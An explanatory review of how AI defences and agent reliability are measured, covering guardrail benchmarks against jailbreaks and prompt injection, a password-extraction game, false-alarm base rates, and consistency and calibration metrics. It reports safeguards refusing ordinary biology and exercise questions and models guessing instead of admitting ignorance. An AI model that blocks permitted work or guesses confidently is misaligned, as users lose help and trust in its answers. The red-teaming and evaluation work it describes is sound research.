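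Apruzzese and colleagues answer that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tactics, and often ignore the model because another part of the system is easier to break. Eykholt and colleagues add that the attackers in published papers have privileges that would be hard to get. They examined a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records, in which the attacker was a doctor or nurse who knew exactly how the detection model worked. Even in a version where the attacker had only partial information, that information covered about 30% of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests in a week.

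They argue that a hospital where staff could obtain all this would have a much larger security problem than a weak detector. An attacker who has to send many odd queries is also conspicuous, and the operator can watch for those queries even if the model can't resist the attack. Reviewers who demand a nearly perfect model ignore these protections.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris compare two models. The ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs and fails on every attack. The robust model's accuracy is lower by z, but it does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Let p be the fraction of inputs that are attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when z is less than A × p. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95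 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does, as they acknowledge. If it does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same equation allows the robust model to lose about 16 points of accuracy. The fraction p can also change, because a shop that is easy to cheat will attract more cheats.

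Evidence about real attackers also covers only the attacks that somebody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues gathered theirs by 2022, before agents that read email or pay refunds were common. Such evidence is still the best basis for estimating next year's losses, or for deciding whether to spend money on a guardrail or on checking returned parcels. The 56.87% success rate against Fable 5.1 would be useless for either. Anthropic calls the threat model "deliberately permissive" in both cards, since real attackers seldom know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt.

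Strong attackers are more useful for comparing defences, because weak ones eventually fail against all of them. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the top for several releases. Operators also need a strong attacker when they decide what to let a system do. Willison (2026), writing about a system that had survived 6,000 attempts, still advised against using a model where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. With a £20 cap on refunds, the shop can reasonably test its assistant against a cheat who gives up after an evening. Before letting the assistant refund £2,000 laptops without asking anyone, the owner should test it against an expert who has a week to attack it.

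## What a defence costs legitimate users

A guardrail that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero, but the online shop's customers would get no answers. Testers therefore have to report how much a defence worsens the service for honest users, along with its security score.

### Five measures for a guardrail

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, report five figures for each guardrail. Two are the false positive rate and the attack success rate, which here counts only attacks that get past both the guardrail and the model's own training to refuse. The other three are:

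- Pass rate: the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through.
- Extra delay: the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it.
- Extra memory: the peak use of graphics-processor memory with the guardrail minus the peak without it.

The tests covered nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, under 13 versions of guardrails. The tests for false positives used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table shows seven of the versions, with false positives measured on the harmful-sounding prompts. The overall score is the average of the five measures, each scaled so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

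| Guardrail | Attack success | Attacks passed | Harmless prompts blocked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| Perplexity Filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | lowest | 0.62 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | about 2% | 0.83 |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | 16.0% | 42.5% | 22.1% | 0.64 |
| WildGuard, checking requests | 14.3% | 35.2% | about 12% | 0.69 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 15.8% | about 2% | 0.78 |
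| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 13.5% | 28.0% | about 10% | 0.51 |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | about 2% | 0.57 |

The approximate false positive rates are calculated from the scaled scores, assuming that the best guardrail had no false positives. They could be up to three percentage points too low.

Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of the attacks, but only 16.3% succeeded, because the model refused many that the guardrail missed. For guardrails that check answers, the pass rate and the success rate are identical, apparently because only harmful answers count as passes. The pass rate therefore makes guardrails that check answers look better than those that check requests.

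GuardReasoner stopped the most attacks when it checked requests, but it also blocked about a tenth of the harmless prompts. WildGuard blocked far fewer harmless prompts when it checked answers, probably because the answer shows whether an alarming question led to anything harmful. However, slightly more attacks succeeded, and users waited longer because a guardrail can't check an answer until the model has written it. Most of the guardrails added half a second or less. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, was among the slowest.

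Perplexity Filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as gibberish, stopped almost none of these attacks. Its overall score is still higher than that of either version of GuardReasoner, because it rarely interferes with legitimate use and adds little delay. A guardrail that does nothing can therefore score well overall, just as one that blocks everything scores well on security.

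The ranking also depends on the weight given to each measure. Prompt Guard comes first partly because it needs almost no memory. If memory didn't count, WildGuard applied to answers would come first with 0.87, and Prompt Guard would drop to fourth with 0.79. The guardrails are probably less secure than the figures suggest, since six of the nine attacks did not adapt to the guardrail being tested.

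### Attackers and users as separate populations

Wang, Ji and colleagues count wrongful blocks one prompt at a time, but a customer may send several messages in a conversation. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, and the errors are independent, a customer who sends ten such messages has a 9.6% chance of being blocked at least once.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a threat model based on whole sessions. A session is a series of messages from one person, who sees each reply before sending the next. The model treats attackers and users as separate populations because a defence affects them differently. Attackers change their messages to get round it, while users mostly want to get on with their task. The researchers define these measures:

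- Attacker failure rate: the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack.
- Session completion rate: the share of users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.
- Attacks per exploit: the average number of attacks sent by the attackers who succeed.

Attacks per exploit can mislead when few attackers succeed. In one test, 83% of attackers failed, but those who succeeded needed only 2.0 attempts on average.

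The developer can combine security and usefulness in one formula:

- V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Here Q measures security, such as the attacker failure rate, and R measures usefulness, such as the session completion rate. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to usefulness. The best defence blocks everything at λ = 0 and nothing at λ = 1.

To get realistic attackers, Pfister and colleagues used an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts from more than 15,000 players, whom they assigned at random to different models and tasks. For users, they took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of general chatbot conversations and wrote 60 borderline prompts, which are legitimate but likely to trigger the defences. These are the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot:

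| Defence | Attackers who failed | Attacks per exploit | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and second model as checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
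| Long instruction, filter and checker | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The word filter blocks any message containing "password" or "secret", even a question about how to protect a password. It stopped about as many attackers as the checking model did but blocked roughly seven times as many legitimate prompts. The combined defence seems weaker than the long instruction alone only because players had to beat all the other defences before they could attempt it. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defence from these results, because they put more work into the long instruction than into the checking model.

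How a developer combines defences affects users as much as which defences the developer chooses. Pfister and colleagues replayed the last prompt from many of the players' sessions against the filter, the checker and the long instruction. A strict rule, which rejected a prompt if any of the three blocked it, stopped 87% of the attacks and let through 62% of the borderline prompts. A lenient rule, which rejected a prompt only if all three blocked it, stopped 15% of the attacks and let through 99% of the borderline prompts. If the two percentages are weighted equally, the strict rule has the higher average (0.75 against 0.57). If letting through borderline prompts counts for three-quarters of the total, the lenient rule has the higher average (0.78 against 0.68).

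A defence can also end the session after a set number of blocked messages. With a limit of three, the combined defence stopped 75% of a set of attacks that had got past the separate defences. If honest users each send ten messages and the defence's errors are independent, then at the GPT-4 rates in the table, the combined defence would shut out fewer than one in 1,000 users who sent ordinary prompts, but about half of those who sent only borderline ones.

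### Worse answers without a refusal

A defence can degrade answers without blocking messages, so counting blocked messages doesn't capture all the damage. An instruction to guard a secret applies to every answer the model writes, including answers to users who don't know the secret exists. Pfister and colleagues therefore compared answers to harmless prompts with and without the defensive instructions. With the long instruction, GPT-4 refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but its median answer was about 15% shorter than the undefended model's. With the short instruction, it was about 2% shorter.

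Nobody rated the answers for quality, so the shorter ones may be just as good. The long instruction also changed the content more than the short one did, as measured by similarity in meaning to the undefended answers. One of the passwords was "impeccable", and a model praised a band's "impeccable musicianship" in reply to a harmless question. GPT-4 included the password in 1.8% of its answers to harmless prompts when it had no defence and in 5.0% when it had the long instruction, but none of the defended answers presented the password as a secret.

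Lower quality is especially hard to detect when the operator hides the cause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models, without telling users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard so that users would see when a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

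Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduces, was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce fewer false positives. This makes some sense, but a hidden safeguard also hides its errors. Users who don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer can't rephrase the request, try another product or report the mistake, so the operator's count of complaints will be too low.

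### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are usually a tiny part of a system's traffic, so even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than true ones. If a system receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests.

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
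| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if p is the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), TPR the share of attacks that the filter catches and FPR its false positive rate, then:

- Share of alarms that are right = (TPR × p) ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

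Catching every attack would barely help, since only 100 of 10,099 alarms, less than 1%, would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per roughly 10,500 legitimate requests.

A laboratory test can easily hide this problem. If half of the test prompts are attacks, 99% of the same filter's alarms will be right. Only the base rate has changed, not the filter's two error rates. Testers who report the share of correct alarms should also report what proportion of the prompts were attacks.

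The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the shop's staff spent three minutes on every alarm, 10,094 alarms would take about 505 hours. With refunds capped at £20, the 95 correct alarms would save at most £1,900. The shop would do better to ask flagged customers for an order number, which takes an honest customer a few seconds. A laboratory trying to stop its model from helping with biological weapons may reasonably accept thousands of false alarms for each attack it stops.

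A filter that uses little compute can also pass suspicious requests to a more accurate one instead of blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The first filter flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system refused only 0.05%, so more than 99% of flagged requests would still have got an answer.

### Which requests get refused

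Researchers test for wrongful refusal by sending a system requests that it ought to answer, and the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which requests they choose. The word filter in the password game blocked 3.4% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of borderline ones. Borderline prompts help find a defence's mistakes, but the rate of wrongful blocks on them doesn't show how often users will encounter them. The samples can also be very small. GPT-4 had about 57 usable borderline prompts, so each wrongful block adds nearly two percentage points to the rate.

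Ordinary prompts can be just as misleading if they come from the wrong setting. General questions about history or cooking would be a poor test of the shop's defence, because many of its honest customers write things a cheat might also write, such as "the parcel never came and I want my money back". The shop needs a sample of its own messages, checked by someone who can tell which were honest. Pfister and colleagues also recommend collecting user data from the application itself.

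Even real conversations from another product give only a rough estimate of how often a defence will refuse requests. Cunningham and colleagues set three versions of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. On Anthropic's traffic, those versions refused only 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%.

An average over all traffic can also hide a heavy burden on people who work on particular topics. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. Yet DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right if few sessions concern those subjects.

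Anthropic deliberately designed its classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests, a "safety margin" that makes them more likely to catch dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In a later post about the biology safeguards, Anthropic said it had expected many false positives among legitimate biology users but had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

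Some of the blocked questions seem to have been ordinary. The pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 questions to Fable 5, including some from a standard academic test. The blocked questions included one about which senses detect chemicals and one about how muscles recover after intense exercise. This is a small test by an unknown author, but it shows that a wide margin can block ordinary questions.

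The results in Anthropic's system cards are more favourable because they cover different subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of wrongful refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A model that refuses fewer requests overall may therefore also refuse too few harmful ones.

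None of these figures shows whether wrongful refusals are more common among some groups, such as people writing in a second language. An operator could calculate the false positive rate separately for each language or group, though it would need to oversample small groups.

### Computing costs and agents' tasks

The extra computing needed for safeguards has fallen sharply in at least one case. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how leading laboratories screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic later put the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

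In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, about three-quarters of the saving in computation came from having a small classifier screen all traffic for a larger one, together with newer models and more efficient software. Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe then cut the remaining computation by a factor of about eight. A probe takes the numbers the model already calculates while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. They estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The larger classifier then runs only on the exchanges the probe flags.

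| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks of requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system that used the least compute didn't have the lowest refusal rate, and the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rates also include any real attacks the systems stopped, so the false positive rates must be somewhat lower.

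The newest system appears to be both cheaper and more secure than the older one, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other laboratories make similar compromises. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs that assessment separately to avoid delaying the reply. However, a verdict that arrives after the reply can't prevent the user from reading it. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment and says that this takes significant computing power.

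For users of agents, the most important harm is unfinished work, because a task can involve dozens of requests and one wrongful block may stop it. If a task takes 50 requests and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.05% per request would interrupt 2.5% of tasks, and a rate of 1% would interrupt 39%. Seconds0 notes that when several agents share a job, a block on one can halt the whole job.

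Few published figures compare agents' task completion with a defence on and off. The closest come from outside testers of Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the model switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in its score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is more informative because some users can make do with a weaker answer, while others need the stronger model.

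Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of the coding agent Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5's. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the quoted figure counts all interventions and doesn't show how many were mistakes, or how many more tasks the agent finished.

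### When one defence weakens another

A defence can also harm users by weakening a protection they already had. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews research on how defences for classifiers affect risks they were not designed to address. The table lists some of the harmful effects it reports. "Evasion" means altering an input so that the classifier mislabels it.

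| Defence | Main purpose | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Prevent evasion | Easier membership inference and copying of the model; wider accuracy gaps between classes |
| Differential privacy | Protect training data | Easier evasion; wider accuracy gaps between groups of people |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Reduce discrimination | Easier evasion, data poisoning and membership inference |
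| Removing unusual training examples | Prevent data poisoning | Easier membership inference for the remaining data; more bias against minorities |

Duddu and colleagues think many of these effects arise from how closely a model fits or memorises its training data. Adversarial training makes a classifier memorise altered versions of its training examples, so its behaviour on those examples differs more from its behaviour on new ones. Membership inference relies on that difference. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence. The noise tends to leave training examples closer to the boundary between labels, so a smaller change can push an input across it.

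Some results go against these tendencies. For example, one study found that differential privacy could make a classifier harder to fool, depending on the training settings. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing such interactions, says that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them.

Two defences can also defeat each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) explains that this happens when one defence depends on a weakness that the other removes, or when the later defence undoes the earlier one's changes. Some watermarks are vulnerable to the first kind of conflict. The developer adds odd examples to the training data so that a stolen copy of the model can be recognised by its responses. A defence that removes odd training examples as suspected poison could remove the watermark too.

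A guardrail can affect security even though it doesn't retrain the model and so can't change what the model has memorised. Fable 5.1's classifier for hacking-related content sent many requests to Opus 4.8, which was much easier to attack with prompt injection. SmoothLLM, another guardrail that Wang, Ji and colleagues tested, changes characters at random in several copies of a request and compares the model's replies. With SmoothLLM, the average attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. Almost all the rise came from one attack spread over several messages, which succeeded 23% of the time against the bare model and 89% of the time with the guardrail. Wang, Ji and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the altered characters may have made it harder for the model to recognise requests that it would otherwise have refused.

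## How dependably a system works in ordinary use

Even if the online shop's defences never hindered honest customers, its assistant could still misread a typo, or refund one customer and refuse another with the same complaint. To find out how often this happens, testers need to use realistic requests, worded in the various ways customers word them, and run each one more than once.

### Turning attacks into reliability tests

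Tan and colleagues propose average-case and worst-case tests, which are attack methods restricted to wordings that ordinary users might write. The tester varies the text along only one dimension, such as spelling, grammar or dialect. Other attacks often vary several dimensions at once, which can produce text that nobody would write and makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

The shop needs a representative sample of its customers' messages to measure the average case, because it must know how often customers use each variant. It can measure the worst case knowing only which variants are possible.

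Testers must also decide what the right output is for each variant. Tan and colleagues give the example of essay-marking software for Singapore, where many people don't speak English at home. In a history exam, a grammatical mistake shouldn't change the mark if the answer is still correct. In a grammar exam, a grammatical mistake should change the mark, but a spelling mistake shouldn't. Software that got this wrong would do the most harm to students with dyslexia and those who learnt English as a second language.

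The full procedure has six steps. First, experts and representatives of the people affected agree on the dimensions, the metric and the pass marks. Testers then find a source of variants for each dimension, build the tests, run them and report the results. After launch, they watch how the system behaves and revise the tests. Tan and colleagues want regulators to keep their own tests hidden from developers, who might otherwise tune a system to pass them.

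Artificial variants may not match real language. For example, a program that rewrites standard English as African American English may produce sentences no speaker would use. Language models may not solve this problem. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) report in *DiaLLM* that models understand dialectal English increasingly well but still write only standard, US-leaning English.

### Typos, dialects and rewording

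Typing errors can make a model much less accurate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Asking the model to work step by step raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the problems lowered it to 70%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) adds typos only to the test questions and leaves the instructions intact, so that any drop in performance comes from misreading the question and not from garbled instructions. This makes the test easier than ordinary use, where people mistype their instructions too.

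Dialect also lowers accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports results on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English. When the researchers put the same questions in Singaporean or African American English, accuracy fell by 5–16 percentage points on a yes-or-no test and 7–20 points on a multiple-choice exam.

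These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the other 40. It gets about 80 right, including 20 lucky guesses. If it guesses afresh when the wording changes, it will lose about ten of those 20, so its accuracy on the 80 questions will fall by about 12.5 points even if dialect makes no difference. Accuracy over all the questions, which doesn't have this problem, also fell, but by less. The small models tested, such as Gemma-2B, generally lost the most.

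*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reviews other studies that found the same pattern, including a test of five English dialects on 12 datasets that showed consistent losses in performance. It also describes a partial remedy. Converting dialect into the standard language first improved translation and sentiment analysis in Vietnamese. The shop could do the same with its customers' messages, though the conversion would pass any mistakes on to the assistant.

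*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a broader study of agents by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, provides the most thorough recent evidence on the effects of rewording.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues define 12 metrics in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They leave deliberate attacks out.

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it takes similar steps at a similar cost.
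- Robustness: how well it copes when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or users word a request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

They calculate outcome consistency by running each task several times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then:

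- Outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed and half fail.

Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The steady agent solves the same 80 of 100 tasks on every run, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. If p is an agent's chance of solving a given task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, p is always 0.8, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

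| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a random task | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in five runs of a random task | 80% | 33% |

The shop could learn which tasks the steady agent fails and send them to staff. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, which would also treat identical customers differently. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent approves a refund request three times and denies the same request twice. This inconsistency could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims.

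A customer who sees the erratic agent fail can try again and will probably succeed, whereas trying again never helps with the steady agent. This is an advantage only if the failure is visible and does no lasting damage, unlike the loyalty-points error that Banerjee and colleagues found only by checking the records.

High consistency isn't always desirable either. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would score well and be of little use.

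With only a few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. Over five runs, the erratic agent would by luck solve about a third of its tasks every time, and each of those would score 1. Its measured consistency would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues chose to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what would happen over many more. An earlier version of their formula made agents look less consistent than they are, because it gave a score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all end the same way. Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to the project's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

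Prompt robustness measures the effect of rewording:

- Prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the original tasks, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks as first worded and 72 after rewording scores 0.9, the second total divided by the first. Because the formula compares only totals, it can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording made the agent fail 15 tasks it had solved and solve 15 it had failed, the score would be 1. Taking each task's lowest score across its wordings, as in Tan and colleagues' worst-case test, would count all 30 of those tasks as failures.

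Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which it breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, rated from 0.25 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. They report safety separately because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide a rare disaster.

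### How far to trust an agent's confidence

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort tasks into bands by stated confidence, with 90–100% in one band, for example. If band b contains n of the N tasks, then:

- Calibration = 1 − the sum over all bands of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|

The Brier score compares confidence with the outcome of each task separately. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

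- Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)² over all tasks

The usual Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better on all their metrics.

The table compares three invented assistants that each handle 80 of 100 requests correctly.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration | Brier score |
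|---|---|---|---|
| Boastful | 100% on every request | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uninformative | 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Informative | 95% on 80 requests (76 correct), 20% on the other 20 (4 correct) | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The uninformative assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which requests it got wrong. With the informative assistant, staff who checked only the 20 low-confidence requests would find 16 of the 20 mistakes. This difference shows up in the Brier score but not in calibration alone.

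Rabanser and colleagues also measure this ability directly, with a score they call discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent whose confidence varied at random would score about 0.5.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

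Each agent attempted every task five times with the original wording. To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task. They also made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

The tests were run with random word choice turned off where a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from technical causes, such as small rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. A business that uses more random settings would probably see less consistency than in these tests.

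Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose only slightly over the 24 months, moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

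Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. On Princeton's leaderboard, prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 and was the lowest of the three robustness scores for 13 of the 15 agents. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.90 on prompt robustness, so it would solve roughly 72% of reworded tasks. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so real customers' wording could have a larger or smaller effect.

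On the airline tasks, the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But there were only 26 of these tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's success rate, and small differences between agents mean little.

The leaderboard also suggests that users should pay little attention to most agents' stated confidence. A user who ignored it and assumed that every task had the agent's average chance of success, a, would get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a), or 0.84 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The most accurate agent's own ratings scored 0.81, and its discrimination was 0.54, little better than chance. For 12 of the 15 agents, the ratings scored worse than this fixed estimate would have. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard combines two benchmarks, but allowing for that would make the agents look worse.

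Before publishing the final results, the researchers fixed a flaw that could have inflated them. Agents could find the answers to some GAIA tasks in an accessible file or on public websites. An agent that looks up the answer every time will appear both accurate and consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability barely improved partly reflects the scale they used. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because it usually failed the same tasks. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness. Because even poor agents score high, there is little room for improvement. Overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score (0.13) was less than half the worst agent's (0.31).

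The results may also be out of date. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so this work does not show whether reliability has improved faster since mid-2026.

### Whether capable agents need separate reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues defend these measures against the objection that they are redundant because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state full confidence, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder. As long as agents are imperfect, two with the same average can behave as differently as the steady and erratic ones do.

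The strength of this reply depends on the agent's accuracy, because an agent that succeeds in a share a of its runs has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)².

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Consistency is well worth measuring at 80% accuracy, the best average on the tracker, because it can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1. At 99% accuracy, an operator learns very little from it. The tracker's six most reliable agents are also its six most accurate, which gives some further support to the objection that measuring reliability adds little to measuring accuracy.

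The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a particular business. For a shop that needs an assistant to handle deliveries and refunds, the harder tasks that researchers have invented don't matter. If the assistant succeeds on 99% of customers' requests, measuring its outcome consistency separately would hardly be worth the trouble.

Robustness and safety are different, and a benchmark success rate can miss problems with both. An agent could solve 99% of the tasks as written and still fail often when customers word them differently. The success rate also wouldn't show whether the failures in the remaining 1% were late replies or refunds of the wrong amount.

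### Guessing instead of abstaining

If a customer asks whether a coat is machine-washable and the assistant lacks the information, it can admit this or guess. An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for either a wrong guess or an admission of ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that this gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question, and introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers.

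Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The 59% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra answers 59% of questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, gives the formula:

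- Guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It counts every wrong answer as a guess, although a model may sometimes be sure of something false.

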